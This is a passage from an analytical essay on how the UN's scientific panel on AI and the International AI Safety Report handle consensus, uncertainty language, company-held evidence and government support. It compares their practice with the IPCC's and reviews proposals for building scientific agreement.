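The UN panel says its report represents a broad consensus and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". At the briefing, Ressa instead called the report "the minimum we all agree on". She said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that members moved towards the centre rather than the most alarming claim.

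These descriptions aren't quite consistent. If members need not endorse every point, some findings may lack unanimous support, and readers can't tell which ones or how many members had doubts about each. Anyone looking for an agreed core needs this information, and the panel could supply it by reporting the number of members who endorse each main finding.

The rules for the *International AI Safety Report* are more explicit about disagreement. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, the writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and they can note remaining dissenting views. Bengio and colleagues follow this rule in the 2026 edition when they write that "Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly" and explain why.

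The sentence is accurate and doesn't imply agreement where there is none. But it omits the range of estimates, which in the surveys ran from around 0.1% to 20% even between groups that had spent weeks discussing the question. It could also appear unchanged in every edition for a decade even if experts' estimates rose tenfold. By contrast, readers of the IPCC reports could see the finding on the cause of warming move from "very likely" to "extremely likely".

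The United Nations panel is more definite, writing that as AI systems gain more agency, "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly". This description would fit an increase from 0.01% to 0.1% or from 5% to 20%. The panel also gives examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs and biological weapons. Loss of control is not among these examples, although Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence on it insufficient.

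The word "likely" can be ambiguous even on less disputed subjects. Bengio and colleagues write that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". Their glossary explains dozens of technical terms but doesn't define "likely", so one reader may take it to mean 60% and another 95%. In an IPCC report, it would mean a probability of at least 66%.

AI assessments can reasonably leave out probabilities. The IPCC tells its authors to state a probability only when they have high confidence in the analysis behind it, and few findings about future AI would meet that standard. Authors could still use the IPCC's confidence scale, which requires them to grade only the evidence and the agreement among experts.

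Bengio and colleagues already describe the strength of the evidence informally. They write that it is now robust for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, while for others it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They could formally grade both evidence and agreement for each finding. Harm from fake intimate images might get "robust evidence, high agreement", while the claim that today's AI behaviour will lead to loss of control might get "limited evidence, low agreement". The grades would show readers that these findings are not equally well established, without anyone having to invent a number.

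### The evidence dilemma and the problem of pace

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face when AI changes faster than researchers can study its effects. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective rules that are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Climate policy involves a similar choice, because the carbon dioxide people emit while they wait will stay in the air for centuries. But the real climate's sensitivity hardly changed between 1979 and 2021, so old measurements remained useful and new ones helped narrow the range of estimates. Tests of a 2025 AI model, by contrast, become less relevant each year to the models people actually use, so waiting may produce better evidence about systems that no longer matter much.

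The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, or grows roughly three to eight times in a year. Even a yearly report can't keep up with that pace. Bengio and colleagues' February 2026 report used evidence published before December 2025. They also issued two shorter updates in 2025. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), appeared in November and dealt with technical safeguards and risk management, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) page. In its July report, the UN panel announced similar briefs on single subjects, such as child safety.

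Producing an assessment quickly can let errors through. In the summary of its preliminary report, the UN panel writes that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter on the economy gives the figure as roughly 60% of employment in the United States, with 1940 as the starting year. The error is minor, but the summary makes a finding about one country seem to apply everywhere, and a round of outside review might have caught it. The IPCC's 2007 assessment took years to write and still contained errors, and the IPCC changed its procedures after the media publicised them.

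Governments can avoid part of the dilemma by adopting rules that produce evidence. The European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already keep databases of AI incidents. Such rules cost little compared with a ban, and they are useful whether the danger is large or small. They work best for harms that happen often. A register of past incidents can't show how likely an unprecedented catastrophe is, though it could record near misses.

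### Evidence that companies hold

Much of the evidence that assessors need belongs to the companies they are assessing. In 2025 private companies produced 91% of notable AI models, according to a count the UN panel cites. The panel writes that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Drug and aircraft makers have to satisfy independent assessors, but confidence in AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

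Bengio and colleagues report that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, or about 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. The percentage comes from one company, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is the only organisation able to search all those users' conversations. If its method missed half the cases, the true number would be nearly a million, and outsiders would have no direct way to find out.

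METR had outside access to assess Anthropic's progress, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers, which is plausible because a description of what speeds up AI research could speed it up elsewhere. But without that evidence, an assessment panel can't check METR's conclusion.

Experts convened in July 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) and Oxford University's AI governance researchers had foreseen this problem. They noted that relying on peer-reviewed research makes an assessment more rigorous but excludes the most current information, which companies hold. Assessors could reduce this conflict by having two or more independent evaluators examine the same confidential files and publish separate estimates. Readers would still not see the files, but they would learn whether the evaluators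 reached the same conclusion.

Both AI assessments already use material from companies. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside any source that an AI company published or that has more than half its authors at such a company. This helps readers judge possible bias, but a paper with four company employees among its ten authors would not get an asterisk, and the rule doesn't mention research that a company paid for.

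The UN panel writes that AI developers are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code. Its only source for this is a blog post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, so the figure probably describes Google rather than the whole industry.

Critics can also object to industry's involvement in the assessments. Companies including Meta, Microsoft and IBM reviewed the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, along with the leading AI developers, and the UN panel has members from the private sector, according to Minkara. The UK government states that industry had no influence over the content of the 2025 report, although the writers considered companies' comments and used them where needed. This must mean that companies could suggest changes but not insist on them.

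Any bias from companies could run either way, since a company may want its products to seem safe but may also gain from making them seem extraordinarily powerful. Excluding companies would remove the people who know the systems best. Publishing their comments and the writers' replies, as the IPCC does, would let readers judge the companies' influence.

### Where governments stand

The clearest record of governments' positions on the UN panel is the vote on 12 February 2026 to appoint its members. According to the United Nations meeting summary, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not record a vote.

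UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* explains that the United States had asked for the recorded vote. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the American mission, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate", according to a report in Newsday. China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of mostly developing countries, regretted the call for a vote. It repeated the bloc's demand for international frameworks that give developing countries a fair part in governing AI.

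The United States objected to the panel's existence before the panel had written anything, so the objection is no evidence that the government disputes the findings. Scientists from the two leading AI powers also take part whatever their governments think, with two panel members from the United States and two from China. Even so, the American position matters far more than one vote in 193. The panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, so these two governments have the most direct authority over the companies whose evidence the panel needs.

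The *International AI Safety Report* has support from a different mix of governments. China, India and Saudi Arabia are among those listed as having nominated advisers in 2026. The United States is not listed, but the list is introduced with the word "including" and so may be incomplete. The UK and India can accept the same scientific findings and still want different things from an agreement, and their ministers' forewords show different priorities. Kanishka Narayan, for the UK, stressed building trust so that more people adopt AI. Ashwini Vaishnaw, for India, linked safety to inclusion and called fair access to data and computing power essential.

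Governments also excluded military uses of AI from the UN panel's scope in the resolution that created it, so the panel does not cover autonomous weapons or military uses of chemical and biological technology. The exclusion presumably made the panel easier for states to accept, but it leaves a serious gap. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* take opposing views, yet both sides want to keep nuclear weapons out of AI's control. The panel can't examine whether any country is moving toward giving AI that control.

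At the launch, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to analyse new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that a report without recommendations could be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

Other statements made that day were less restrained. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to wait, and Ressa said in the press release that the risks to societies, security and the human species were too high. Whether a risk is too high depends on what people are willing to accept as well as on the evidence. A government that already suspects the panel of political motives could cite these remarks, even though they are not in the report.

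### Proposals for building agreement

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace concluded from its 2024 meeting that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on the risks of AI. Including more countries wins political support but slows the work and makes its purpose less clear, and covering every topic that matters to someone can make a report incoherent. On this view, several assessments should divide the work.

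Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN panel, which also covers subjects such as education, farming and human rights. However, Bengio worked on both, as did the computer scientists Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who were senior advisers to the report and members of the panel. The UN panel also cites the report for several of its claims, including the evidence dilemma. When the two agree, a reader should therefore not count them as two independent assessments.

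The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written before the General Assembly settled the panel's rules, proposed a different plan. It recommended publishing notes of dissent and letting an advisory council revise the report's language if two thirds agreed to each change. The council would also approve the final report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. This was meant to win political support without giving any one member a veto.

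Voting would prevent a single government from delaying approval, as it can at the IPCC, but such delays are a small part of the IPCC's problem. Governments approved the 2021 summary in 11 days, after years of drafting and review. The greater danger of voting is that a political majority could change a scientific finding. In a council of 30 members, 20 could soften a sentence that every scientist on the panel supported. At the IPCC, governments can't easily change a finding without the authors' consent, and an AI panel with voting would need an equally strong safeguard. Outvoting the United States would also do little to persuade it.

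Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford computer scientist who helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, has proposed that the NeurIPS conference lead the work of building scientific consensus on AI policy and learn from the IPCC. The proposal has practical advantages because thousands of researchers already attend, and a conference can ask them to vote on precise statements every year without waiting for governments to agree on a mandate.

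A NeurIPS consensus would carry the most weight on questions about how AI systems work. But Field's survey drew mainly on people who had published at NeurIPS, and most respondents did not know the basic idea of instrumental convergence, which matters in the argument about loss of control. Machine-learning researchers also have no special knowledge of labour markets or biological weapons. The organisers could invite other specialists and report each group's answers separately.

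Experts have found it easier to agree on what to study. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities for AI safety, including how to specify what a system should do, verify that it does so, monitor it in use and make society more resilient. The planning committee included Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. People who think catastrophe is very unlikely can support research on verification as readily as people who expect one, so their agreement on priorities is weak evidence of how large they think the danger is.

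Any of these bodies could also agree too early. Ressa said that the UN panel's members, from every region, looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusion. Varied backgrounds make agreement more credible, but they can't compensate for thin evidence. If an official panel published a forecast as a consensus and it turned out to be wrong, it would mislead every government that relied on it.

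An assessment can reduce this risk by separating its findings about the present from its forecasts. The panel can also ask its members for private estimates before they discuss a question, as the IPCC's guidance suggests. If the panel then published those estimates, readers could see whether its members had agreed from the start or had given way to one another during the discussion.
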